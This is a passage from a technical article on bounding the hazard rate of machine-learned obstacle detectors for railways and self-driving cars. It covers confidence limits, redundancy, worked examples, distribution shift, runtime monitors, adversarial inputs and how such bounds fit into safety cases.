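| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | not applicable | 2 |
| Two modules, 2oo2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| Three modules, 3oo3 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Three modules, 2oo3 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | none |

If the modules are independent, adding the third one cuts the hazard rate by a factor of about 600. If they share 1% of their misses, it cuts the hazard rate by only about 14% and increases false stops by half. In that case, the team would do better to find out what causes the shared misses, or to replace the third camera module with a different sensor.

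The hazard rate with two modules is about twice the THR, which Peleska and colleagues describe as only slightly above it. Reducing each channel's miss probability from 4% to 3.3% would meet the THR if the misses were independent. They also suggest that better channels could permit 2oo3 voting, in which two modules that detect no obstacle outvote one that does. This would eliminate most false stops, but the train would also fail to stop when only one module correctly reports an obstacle. To meet the THR, each channel could miss only 2.5% of obstacles, even with full independence, and any misses shared by just two modules would also become dangerous.

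Abstention causes stops in bad conditions even when the track is clear. A train that runs all year and stops whenever there is fog loses about 88 hours a year if fog is present 1% of the time. It can recover some of this time by slowing down instead, if it can still stop within the distance at which its sensors work reliably. In the yard tests, the train slowed down for a person in a protection zone and stopped only for a person on or very near the track.

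## Combining the estimates into a bound on the hazard rate

To bound the hazard rate, engineers multiply an upper limit on the demand rate by an upper limit on the miss probability, then add the hardware failure rate. Each limit may be too low by chance. The probabilities of these errors add up, so two limits at 97.5% confidence give a bound at 95% confidence. Engineers disagree about how the remaining 5% should count against the tolerable hazard rate (THR).

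### Multiplying two upper limits

Let *U₁* be an upper limit on the demand rate that fails with probability at most δ₁, and *U₂* an upper limit on the miss probability that fails with probability at most δ₂. If no other barrier prevents the hazard, then:

*hazard rate ≤ U₁ · U₂, with confidence at least 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂)*

The product can be too low only if at least one of the limits is too low, which has probability at most δ₁ + δ₂, even if both limits come from the same data. With independent data the confidence rises to (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), but for two 97.5% limits that is only 95.06% instead of 95%. The true confidence is usually higher than either figure, because when one limit is slightly too low, the other is often high enough to keep the product from being too low.

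Each additional estimate needs its own share of δ. In a detector with several channels, *U₂* must bound the probability that all of them miss the same obstacle. If engineers calculate *U₂* from an estimated β, the estimate of β also needs a share.

Some models contain many estimates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) divides the permitted failure probability equally among the bins into which it sorts the system's states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) adds up the failure probabilities for every pair of a true state and a possible observation, and notes that known structure in the data could justify a tighter rule. Even under the simple rule, with 100 limits at a combined confidence of 95%, each limit needs only about 2.5 times as many error-free tests as it would alone.

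### How much testing the decomposition saves

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, proposed this decomposition for a car that brakes for stationary objects on a straight road. In one of their examples, they want 90% confidence that the car causes at most one collision per million kilometres. They split this limit into two claims, that the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres and that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the obstacles it meets. Proving both takes 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 kilometres of observed road.

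Proving the same limit directly takes about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The two plans are similarly hard to pass. If the true obstacle rate and miss probability are both half their limits, the car has about an 80% chance of passing each separate test, and so about a 64% chance of passing both. It has a 56% chance of passing the direct test.

Most of this saving comes from staging the obstacles. At one obstacle per 2,000 kilometres, a car would have to drive about 32 million kilometres to meet 15,922 real ones, far more than the direct test requires. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore suggest using laboratory experiments for the perception samples and public data for the obstacle rate. This assumes that the staged obstacles are as difficult as real ones, and neither confidence level accounts for the chance that they are not.

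Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat successive images more cautiously than Pai does. The car receives several distance estimates as it approaches an obstacle, and it brakes if any one of them is below the threshold. They assume the worst possible dependence, in which the estimates fail together. The probability of hitting the obstacle is then at most the error probability of the most reliable estimate, and having several images does not reduce this bound further. To prove that a car is unsafe, they instead assume that the errors are independent. A car that exceeds the limit even under this favourable assumption needs a better perception system, because a better analysis would not bring it within the limit.

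The automotive standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, includes the method in an annex. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with nine other ways to shorten road tests. It also describes how to estimate the two factors in turn, using the upper limit on the first to set the pass mark for the second.

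Betschinske and colleagues use the example of an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. This happens only after the software has falsely predicted a collision, and only some false predictions lead to braking. If false predictions are much more common than false braking, engineers can estimate the rate of false predictions from a fairly short drive. But they also need the probability that a false prediction leads to braking, and simulations showed that estimating it from the same road test takes additional driving. Recordings from an older car could provide the data if its false predictions resembled those of the new one, but there is no established method yet for proving that they do. Betschinske and colleagues give no figure for how much test driving could be avoided, and conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road tests.

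A robot that works beside people provides an example with a learned component. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use neural networks to predict where a person's joints will be, and stop the robot if it could reach them. They limit the rate of dangerous failures to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 99.999% confidence, which is the product of three factors:

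- The system checks the robot's path 900,000 times per hour.
- A prediction fails with a probability of at most 0.013.
- A failed prediction leads to a dangerous contact with a probability of at most about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, based on four contacts in 265 billion simulated placements of the person around the robot.

The last factor is less certain than one would expect from the number of placements, because all of them reuse the same 436 or so failed predictions and all the test motions came from one person. More placements would make the limit more precise for these failures, but would not show how the networks fail with other people. Thumm and colleagues restrict their claim to their test distribution and call the result necessary but not sufficient for the performance level they aim at.

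### A calculation from start to finish

Suppose a railway wants to use a single-channel obstacle detector, and the THR is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the least strict rate in the SIL 1 band. Observers have recorded 20 obstacles in 10,000 hours of operation. The developers have tested the detector in 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, and its hardware causes the hazard at a known rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The team wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05, and it allocates 0.025 to each of the two estimates.

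1. **Demand rate.** The observed rate is 2 × 10⁻³ per hour. If obstacles arrive independently at a constant rate, 20 or fewer would appear with a probability of 0.025 when the expected number is 30.9. The upper limit is therefore 30.9 ÷ 10,000, or 3.09 × 10⁻³ per hour.
2. **Miss probability.** The zero-error rule in its exact form gives 1 − 0.025^(1/3,000), or 1.23 × 10⁻³.
3. **Missed obstacles.** The product of the two limits is 3.80 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
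4. **Total.** Adding the hardware gives 4.80 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
5. **Comparison.** The total is just under half the THR, so the detector meets it at 95% confidence.

The team could have planned a shorter test. After the first step, they could have divided the detector's share of the THR, 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, by the demand limit to get a permitted miss probability of 2.9 × 10⁻³. About 1,270 encounters without a miss would have been enough to show that the detector was within this limit. The longer test allows for a few misses or some dependence between encounters, as the next table shows.

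| Test result | Upper limit on the miss probability | Bound on the hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 3,000 independent encounters | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One miss | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two misses | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three misses | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.002 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No misses, but encounters in groups of two | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No misses, but encounters in groups of ten | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

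One miss raises the bound by 40%, but the detector still passes. With three misses, the bound exceeds the THR by 0.2%, so the detector fails. Dependence between runs raises the bound more than these misses do. In the last row, the team drives past each of 300 obstacles ten times, and for each obstacle the detector gets either all ten runs right or all ten wrong. The test then counts as only 300 encounters, and the bound is almost four times the THR.

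Real groups are rarely so uniform. Thumm and colleagues faced a similar problem because consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses. They measured how long prediction failures tend to persist and divided the number of predictions accordingly. This correction only works if some failures were observed, so a team whose detector never missed has to assume the worst case or count each group once.

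### Which input matters most

More test encounters would improve this bound the most. Another 3,000 without a miss would lower it from 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, while perfect hardware would lower it to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the hours of observation, with obstacles appearing at the same rate, would lower it only to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, because the 20 obstacles already recorded determine the demand rate fairly well.

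The team can also divide δ differently. Giving 0.01 to the demand rate and 0.04 to the miss probability lowers the bound by about 5% with the same data and overall confidence level. The team must choose the split before it sees the data.

These comparisons account only for sampling error. The two limits are multiplied, so the detector still meets the THR if either one is up to 2.4 times too low. If the encounters came in groups of three, the limit on the miss probability would be too low by more than that. The demand rate could be wrong by far more, since counting all dangerous events rather than only large objects changed it ninefold in the Serbian survey. An assessor should therefore check what the observers counted as an obstacle before examining the encounters, although on statistical grounds alone the encounters would come first.

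Other parts of the system can contribute more to the risk than the classifier. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varied the failure rates in a model of a self-driving car and found that the driving policy, which decides how the car reacts, had the dominant effect. In some runs the policy was 100 to 1,000 times more likely to fail after a perception failure than after a correct detection, but perception failures were so rare that accidents after correct detections still determined the result. The railway calculation leaves out such accidents because its hazard is an unreported obstacle. If the hazard were a collision instead, and the brakes stopped the train too late for one reported obstacle in 1,000, those collisions would add about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour to the hazard rate.

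### Charging the doubt to the failure budget

The calculation gives a rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a confidence of 95%, but a THR is a single rate. Kaindl and Kramer proposed comparing such a bound with the THR but do not specify how the comparison should account for δ.

Braband and Schäbe count it as part of the permitted failures. They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements in each class follow a normal distribution, and the classifier answers "left" if the measurement is at or below a boundary *z*. Suppose the dangerous error is to call a left object "right". Its probability is:

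*α = 1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ)*

Here *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left class, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below the given value. The developers know neither parameter, so they estimate both from a sample and replace the estimates with upper confidence limits, each of which fails with probability γ. (The paper's text asks for the upper limit on this mean, but its formula gives the lower one, which would understate the error.) The algorithm's half of the SIL 1 budget of 0.1 failures per demand then has to cover the error and both possible failures of the limits:

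*0.05 = α + 2γ*

Braband and Schäbe choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. To see the effect, suppose the developers measure 100 left objects, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The upper limits are then about 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation. To keep α at 0.025, the boundary has to lie 1.96 of these larger standard deviations above the larger mean:

*z = 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19 ≈ 2.56*

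Without any allowance for uncertainty, a boundary at 2.56 would have an error probability of 0.5%. The rule assigns it 5%, ten times as much. Half of that 5% allows for doubt about the limits, and most of the rest comes from using the limits instead of the estimates.

The rule is justified if γ is a degree of belief, as Braband and Schäbe intend. The classifier fails on at most a share α of demands if the limits hold, but might fail on every demand if they don't. The total probability of failure is then at most α + 2γ. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a classifier whose limits fail is always wrong.

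For strict requirements, this assumption has the largest effect on the bound. SIL 4 permits at most 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. With γ = 0.0125, the term 2γ is 250 times that maximum, even if the classifier makes no errors. More test data cannot bring the bound below the maximum unless the confidence level also rises. To meet the algorithm's half of the SIL 4 budget with the same proportions, each limit would have to hold with 99.99875% confidence.

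In the two-class example, 100 measurements would still be enough if the developers moved the boundary to about six standard deviations. This works only because they assume a normal distribution, which lets them calculate the probability of values they have never observed. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for images of obstacles, so developers have to count encounters.

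The same rule does not apply directly to an hourly limit, because δ is a probability and a THR is a rate. The railway calculation has to multiply the doubt about the miss probability by the demand rate, since a detector that misses everything causes the hazard at every demand. This gives 0.025 × 3.09 × 10⁻³, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This term alone is nearly eight times the THR, although the detector would otherwise meet the THR by a wide margin.

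### Separate confidence or an expected rate

In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) described a less drastic way to account for doubt. Safety analyses often support a weaker backup claim that holds even if the main claim is wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the probability of an accident is at most 10⁻⁷, and certain that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The overall probability of an accident is then at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Without the backup claim, the assessor would have to assume that an accident is certain if the main claim is wrong, and the bound would be about 0.01.

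A test provides many such backup claims. If a detector passes *n* encounters without a miss, the upper limit on its miss probability is about ln(1/δ) ÷ *n* for every value of δ. If the true miss probability exceeds the 95% limit, it does not follow that the detector misses everything, because the 99.9% limit is only 2.3 times higher. If we treat δ as a degree of belief, as Braband and Schäbe do, and average the limit over all values of δ from 0 to 1, we get 1/*n*. This is almost exactly the Bayesian expected miss probability under a uniform prior, 1/(*n* + 2).

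The next table shows how many encounters without a miss each approach requires. For the approach that counts the doubt δ toward the bound, the table uses the δ that requires the fewest encounters.

| Limit per demand | Rate at 95% confidence, reported separately | Doubt charged in full | Bayesian expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | about 113 | 18 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | about 10,200 | 1,000 |
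| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | about 128,000 | 10,000 |

Adding the full doubt (one minus the confidence level) to the bound makes a strict limit impossible to meet at 95% confidence, because the doubt alone is 5%, so the test needs a higher confidence level. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, the shortest test uses 99.9992% confidence and takes about four times as many encounters as the usual 95% test.

In the railway example, the expected demand rate is 2.1 × 10⁻³ per hour and the expected miss probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, both under uniform priors. If the two estimates are independent, their product is 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and adding the hardware's hazard rate brings the total to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. One observed miss would raise the total to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. An expected rate is easy to compare with a THR because it already includes the uncertainty in the estimates, and a THR also limits the expected number of hazards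 per hour.

Using the Jeffreys prior instead of a uniform prior would halve the expected miss probability after a test without errors. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge. The expected miss probability also hides differences that matter to an authority. A detector known to miss one obstacle in 1,000 has the same expected miss probability as one that has a 99.9% chance of being perfect and a 0.1% chance of missing every obstacle. If a railway installs the second detector on all its trains, there is a 0.1% chance that none of them will detect any obstacles.

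Reporting the rate and the confidence separately keeps this information visible. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that risk assessment needs a quantitative measure of confidence in each claim. But somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough. ISO 21448 sets no minimum and uses 67% in its example. Raising this to 99% makes a test without failures 4.2 times as long. Betschinske and colleagues, who give the factor as 4.6, warn that lowering the confidence without a good reason could look like negligence.

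The stated confidence also leaves out the possibility that the analysis itself is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly pre-operation assessments can fail. If the staged encounters were too easy, a confidence of 99.999% would be as misleading as one of 95%.

The separate report is the best main result for a THR because it needs no prior and an assessor can check it against the data. The authority and the developer should agree on the confidence level before testing begins. The expected rate is a useful second figure, especially for comparing two designs, as long as the developer states the prior. Counting the full doubt against the budget makes sense only when nobody can support a backup claim, and test data nearly always support one.

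## When use departs from the test conditions

A limit on the miss probability is valid only for the mix of obstacles and weather in which developers tested the classifier. If one obstacle in 1,000 belongs to a new kind that the classifier always misses, a proven limit of 10⁻⁴ rises to 1.1 × 10⁻³. Developers can test difficult conditions separately and make the train stop outside the tested ones, but the monitors meant to detect problems in service still overlook many errors or reject many good images. A limit on the average miss probability over ordinary inputs also does not apply when someone deliberately searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

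### How quickly a bound weakens

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use. A fixed classifier gives the same answers in both, so only the probabilities change:

*error in use − error in the test conditions = Σ w(x) · (Q(x) − P(x))*

As before, w(x) is 1 for a wrong answer. The sum is largest if the classifier is wrong on exactly the inputs that have become more frequent. It then equals the total variation distance, which is the total probability that has moved from some inputs to others. Therefore:

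*error in use ≤ error in the test conditions + total variation distance*

The toy classifier that misses every obstacle in fog reaches this worst case. Foggy views make up 1% of obstacle views on the inland line and 20% on the coastal line, so the distance between the two distributions of views is 0.19, and the error probability rises by the same amount.

For a limit of 10⁻⁴, a distance of 0.001 can make the true error probability eleven times too high. This worst case is plausible because conditions that become more common in use were often rare in the training data. The shift is also easy to overlook, since a kind of obstacle that makes up one demand in 1,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000 demands.

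Suppose 1% of demands arise outside the tested conditions and the classifier misses half of them. This adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the miss probability, which is 50 times the limit of 10⁻⁴. If a monitor detects 95% of these demands and stops the train, the addition falls to 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, which is still 2.5 times the limit. The monitor would have to detect 99% to reduce the addition to half the limit.

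The calculation also assumes that the monitor overlooks easy and difficult obstacles equally often. If the classifier misses all of the 5% of demands that the monitor overlooks, the addition is 0.0005 instead of 0.00025.

### Describing the conditions so that testers can sample them

An operational design domain (ODD) such as "normal weather" is too vague to sample from, because two testers would collect different data from it. The description needs measurable quantities with limits, such as a visibility of at least 500 metres. It also needs the frequency of each condition, which Pai calls a key requirement when defining an ODD.

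These frequencies must be shares of demands, not of hours. Weather records may show that storms blow for 1% of the year, but if half of all fallen trees come down in storms, storms account for half of the demands from fallen trees.

The system must be able to measure, in service, each condition that limits its use. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define an operational design domain (ODD) for a network that finds the runway during a landing. The ODD limits the aircraft's position and attitude, for example to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees, and it excludes fog and rain. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in a public training set met the position and attitude limits. The images carry no weather data, so the monitor that enforces this ODD checks only position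 and attitude and would let the network continue in fog.

Developers can also derive the ODD from measured performance. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, recorded the weather, scene, time of day and image quality for thousands of road images and noted where a detector missed objects. An algorithm sorted the images into ten groups, and the detector was unreliable in two of them, clear nights and overcast days on city streets, each at particular values of brightness and contrast. Salvi and colleagues then wrote an ODD in ISO 34503 format that excludes these two combinations of conditions. About 87% of a separate set of images fell within it.

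Developers who use test results to choose the operational design domain (ODD) keep the conditions in which the detector happened to do well. After setting the ODD, they have to calculate the bound from a fresh sample, as they would whenever data has been reused.

### Separate targets for night, rain and fog

If developers set a separate limit for each condition, the bound no longer depends on how often each condition occurs. The overall miss probability is an average of the miss probabilities for each condition, weighted by how often the conditions occur, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A detector that meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ by day, at night, in rain and in fog also meets it in any mixture of the four, as long as each condition in service resembles the same condition in the test.

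This independence requires more testing. To show all four limits with a joint confidence of 95%, developers have to divide δ by four, so each condition needs about 43,800 encounters without a miss, for a total of about 175,000 instead of 30,000. A looser limit for a rare condition requires fewer encounters, but the amount it adds again depends on the condition's share. A limit of 5 × 10⁻³ in fog adds only 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the inland line, but 10⁻³ on the coastal line.

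Patel and Jung examined what happens when developers set up a detector in one condition and use it in another. Their car detector consists of four neural networks that process LiDAR data, and it rejects a detection if the networks disagree too much. The test has three steps:

1. In one condition, such as clear weather, choose the highest rejection threshold that keeps the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit.
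2. Use the same threshold in another condition, such as rain, and calculate a confidence interval for that share.
3. If the whole interval lies below the limit, the target holds there too. If the whole interval lies above it, the target fails. Otherwise the data do not decide the question.

A threshold chosen in clear weather to keep the share below 10% gave about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. In rain, the target was missed only at the 5% and 10% limits, which were exploratory. At the stricter 1% limit, it was missed in some of the trials that changed the distance. Patel and Jung excluded night recordings and had no separate condition for fog.

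The usual quality measure, AUROC, did not show the problem in rain. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so it does not depend on how common wrong detections are. Wrong detections rose from 33% of all detections in clear weather to 42% in rain, but AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.856 because the detector separated wrong detections from correct ones slightly better in rain.

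Passing a test can also be misleading. When a threshold chosen under one condition met the 1% limit under another, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The detector made few false reports because it reported few cars, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects. For railway obstacle detection, the target on missed objects would be more important than the one on false reports.

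These results are a warning but not proof, because they count single frames rather than independent recorded sequences. Counting sequences instead gave a decision in only 5 of 240 comparisons. The dataset had 24 daytime recordings in rain, but a limit of 1% requires at least 299 error-free recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it.

Developers can also keep a running estimate of the failure probability in each condition instead of setting a pass mark. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations. For example, rain, wind and time of day, with two values each, give eight situations. Each observation in service updates the estimate for its situation, and the overall estimate weights the situations by how likely they are to occur. With a uniform prior and no failures, 300 successes in fog and 29,700 in clear weather give expected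 failure probabilities of 0.33% and 0.003% respectively, which shows where evidence is lacking.

When the weather is uncertain, Herd and colleagues divide each observation among the possible situations, which could distort the estimate for a rare condition. If the system always assigns a 1% probability to fog in clear weather, the 29,700 clear encounters add 297 imaginary successes in fog, and the estimate for fog falls by half.

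### Reweighting the test data for a known shift

When developers know how the shares have changed, they can multiply each test result by Q(x)/P(x). Patel and Jung cite an earlier proof that such weights restore a statistical guarantee if only the input frequencies have changed. For the move from the inland to the coastal line, a result from a foggy night gets the weight 0.05 ÷ 0.002 = 25 and one from a clear day gets 0.81, so one missed obstacle on a foggy night counts as much as about 31 misses on clear days.

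Reweighting cannot provide evidence about conditions that the test left out. If it never snowed during the test, P(x) is zero for snow and no finite weight exists. The assumed share of each condition in use also has to be right. Suppose a detector misses 2% of obstacles on foggy nights and almost none otherwise. If foggy nights make up 10% of the demands instead of the assumed 5%, the true miss probability is about 0.001 higher than calculated.

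### Abstaining outside the applicability domain

For unknown shifts, developers can use the applicability domain that Kaindl and Kramer proposed. The classifier abstains outside this domain, and inside it the rates of missed detections and false alarms have to stay below set limits.

The runway study defines a simple version of such a domain. Dario and colleagues calculated the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values) and amount of edges in every training image. For each property, they set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outer 1%. If a new image falls outside any of these limits, the system rejects it before the network processes it.

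Developers have to fix the rejection rule's limits before the acceptance test and count only misses on accepted inputs. The resulting bound covers the classifier and the rejection rule together. However, the rule can still accept an image of an unfamiliar object if its brightness and edges are ordinary. A rule that judges one image at a time also cannot detect a change in how often a condition occurs. For example, if the test included fog, the rule accepts every foggy image, even after the train moves from a line with 1% fog to one with 20%.

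### Putting the monitor in the fault tree

A run-time monitor checks the classifier while it operates and triggers a safe reaction, such as braking, when it suspects an error. The part of the miss probability that arises outside the tested conditions is then:

*P(demand is outside) × P(monitor raises no alarm) × P(classifier misses, given no alarm)*

In the fault tree, these three events are the inputs to an AND gate, and an OR gate combines its output with the misses inside the tested conditions. The tree should also include failures of the monitor itself. If the monitor's fog sensor has an undetected fault 1% of the time, the monitor's detection rate falls from 95% to 94%, and the 0.00025 in the mixture example rises to about 0.0003. If the monitor uses the same camera as the classifier, a dirty lens can disable both.

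By the zero-error rule, showing a detection rate of 95% takes 59 independent demands outside the tested conditions, all recognised as such, and showing 99% takes 299. These numbers are small, but nobody can randomly sample conditions that nobody has thought of. A detection rate measured in fog and snow applies only to those conditions, and using it for others is an assumption.

### How many errors monitors catch

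Published results are mostly too weak to support a detection rate of 95% without making the system unusable. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitor a LiDAR detector by following patterns in its internal signals over several frames. Their monitor has to recognise frames in which the detector missed a road user ahead, as it did in 15% of the test frames. Dario and colleagues combined their ODD and image-property checks with a third monitor that compares values in the network's last layer with those typical of correct detections. Salvi and colleagues used their ten groups of images to predict misses from the conditions.

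The next table is calculated from their results. A monitor that rejected inputs at random would catch a share of errors equal to the share of inputs it rejected, so only the difference between the two columns is useful.

| Monitor | Errors caught | All inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, set to catch half the errors | 50% | 28% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, set to catch 95% | 95% | 79% |
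| Dario and colleagues, all three monitors, ordinary test images | 48% | 41% |
| Dario and colleagues, last two monitors, light artificial fog | 48% | 47% |
| Dario and colleagues, last two monitors, dense artificial fog | 97% | 96% |
| Salvi and colleagues, misses that could cause a collision | 0% | 3% |

In light fog, the runway monitors did barely better than chance. In dense fog they rejected nearly everything, which is reasonable, but an ordinary visibility sensor could do the same. The network was wrong on 20% of the ordinary test images and on about 18% of those that the three monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability insufficient for safety-critical systems. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety, although it caught none of the dangerous misses within their ODD. They attribute this to how few dangerous misses remained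 there.

The detector's own confidence is no substitute. In the LiDAR study, a monitor that used the highest confidence score in each frame did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore higher scores.

A monitor trained specifically on missed people did better in familiar conditions. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a person detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose image network and rejects the image if the two don't match. With the threshold set so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of good images, the share of people the detector missed among accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. In images of bad weather, it fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The paper claims in its conclusion that the detector also finds 85% of people in unfamiliar kinds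 of images, but its results give an average of 34.2%.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, report the best rate of detecting failures. Their monitor applies a written rule that the detector must report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector had misclassified the pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

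However, Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks, which favours the monitor. The monitor missed two of 31 failures, so the upper limit on its miss probability at 95% confidence is about 19%. Using this limit in the mixture example gives 0.00095 instead of 0.00025.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them from the natural distribution. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle view in 10,000 and an attacker has a copy of the detector. The attacker can find a missed view by testing ordinary views at random, which takes 10,000 attempts on average, and a directed search can be much faster. If the attacker then recreates this view on the track, the miss probability for that demand is 1. The total variation distance between the natural inputs and the attacker's inputs can be close to 1, so the bound from the test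 provides no guarantee.

Engineers also cannot simply add attacks to the demand rate, because the frequency of attacks depends on what attackers know and want, and one success may encourage others. Adding networks or monitors makes an attack harder but does not reliably prevent it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an image designed to deceive both of their networks could pass their monitor.

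Robustness verification addresses part of this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. For example, a classifier with two inputs *a* and *b* might report an obstacle when 0.8*a* − 0.5*b* + 0.1 is positive. For *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the result is 0.38. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, the result can fall by at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13, so it stays positive and the classifier provably still reports the obstacle. If the attacker can change each input by 0.3, the result can fall by 0.39, to −0.01, so the attacker can hide the obstacle.

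For a deep network, a program can calculate such ranges layer by layer. The ranges usually become wider than necessary, so a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. Yang and Wang note that these methods provide strong guarantees before deployment but scale poorly to networks of the size used in practice and are limited in the kinds of properties they can express.

Developers can combine these proofs with a test by counting an encounter as passed only if the detector reports the obstacle and the proof succeeds. If all 30,000 encounters in a test pass, they can claim with 95% confidence that an attacker limited to these small changes could hide at most one natural obstacle in 10,000. This claim is stronger than an ordinary test supports, and it also covers other disturbances of the same size, such as slight camera noise.

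The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as a grey sheet over an obstacle, or an attacker who chooses the scene as well as the change. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right, so a network can be perfectly robust and still miss every obstacle in fog. Kaindl and Kramer point out that two well-known papers on the "safety verification" of neural networks in fact deal with this kind of robustness.

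### When to recompute the bound

Operators can look for several signs that a bound no longer holds:

- **The conditions have changed.** If fog should account for 1% of demands but 10 of the last 300 occurred in fog, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.1%.
- **The detector misses too much.** With a true miss probability of 10⁻⁴, two or more misses among the first 1,000 obstacles have a probability of about 0.5%.
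- **The monitor's alarm rate changes.** More alarms suggest unfamiliar inputs, while a sudden absence of alarms may mean that the monitor is broken.
- **The channels disagree more or less often than in the test.** A decrease can be a bad sign too, because two channels that both miss an obstacle agree.
- **Uncertainty values shift.** Patel and Jung found such a shift between two separately trained detectors and suggest watching these values in service, which requires no labels.

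Repeated checks also cause false alarms. A monthly check that wrongly reports a change 1% of the time has an 11% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A single warning should therefore prompt an investigation before anyone discards the bound.

Some events require a new calculation even without any warning sign.

| Event | What to recompute |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the classifier | Miss probability, from a new test or from reserved recordings |
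| The operator changes the camera, its position or its image processing | Miss probability and the monitor's detection rate |
| The train moves to another line or timetable | Demand rate and the share of each condition |
| The operator permits new weather or higher speeds | Miss probability in the added conditions |
| Engineers change the monitor's threshold | Share of errors caught and number of false stops |
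| The detector misses an obstacle in service | The bound, with this miss included |
| Someone finds errors in the test labels | Every bound that used those labels |

The operator doesn't always have to stop the service during this work. If the miss probability has increased only in fog, the evidence for clear weather remains valid, and the train can still run then as long as a reliable visibility measurement is used to keep it out of fog.

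## How the calculation fits safety standards and assessment

To approve a train, an assessor needs more than a bound below the tolerable hazard rate (THR). The assessor first has to accept that a classifier's built-in errors may count towards the THR, and the main railway standards have no rule for this. The assessor also needs evidence on matters the bound does not cover, such as whether the software around the classifier works correctly. Developers therefore present the bound as one claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

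### Whether built-in errors may have a probability

Safety standards control systematic faults through the development process, for good reasons. Relays inevitably wear out, but an engineer who finds a software fault can remove it, and should do so even if it rarely causes a failure. Copies of the software also fail together, so adding identical channels, a common remedy for random failures, does not help. If a thousand trains run into low sun on the same morning, their detectors may all fail within the hour, whereas a thousand relays fail at different times.

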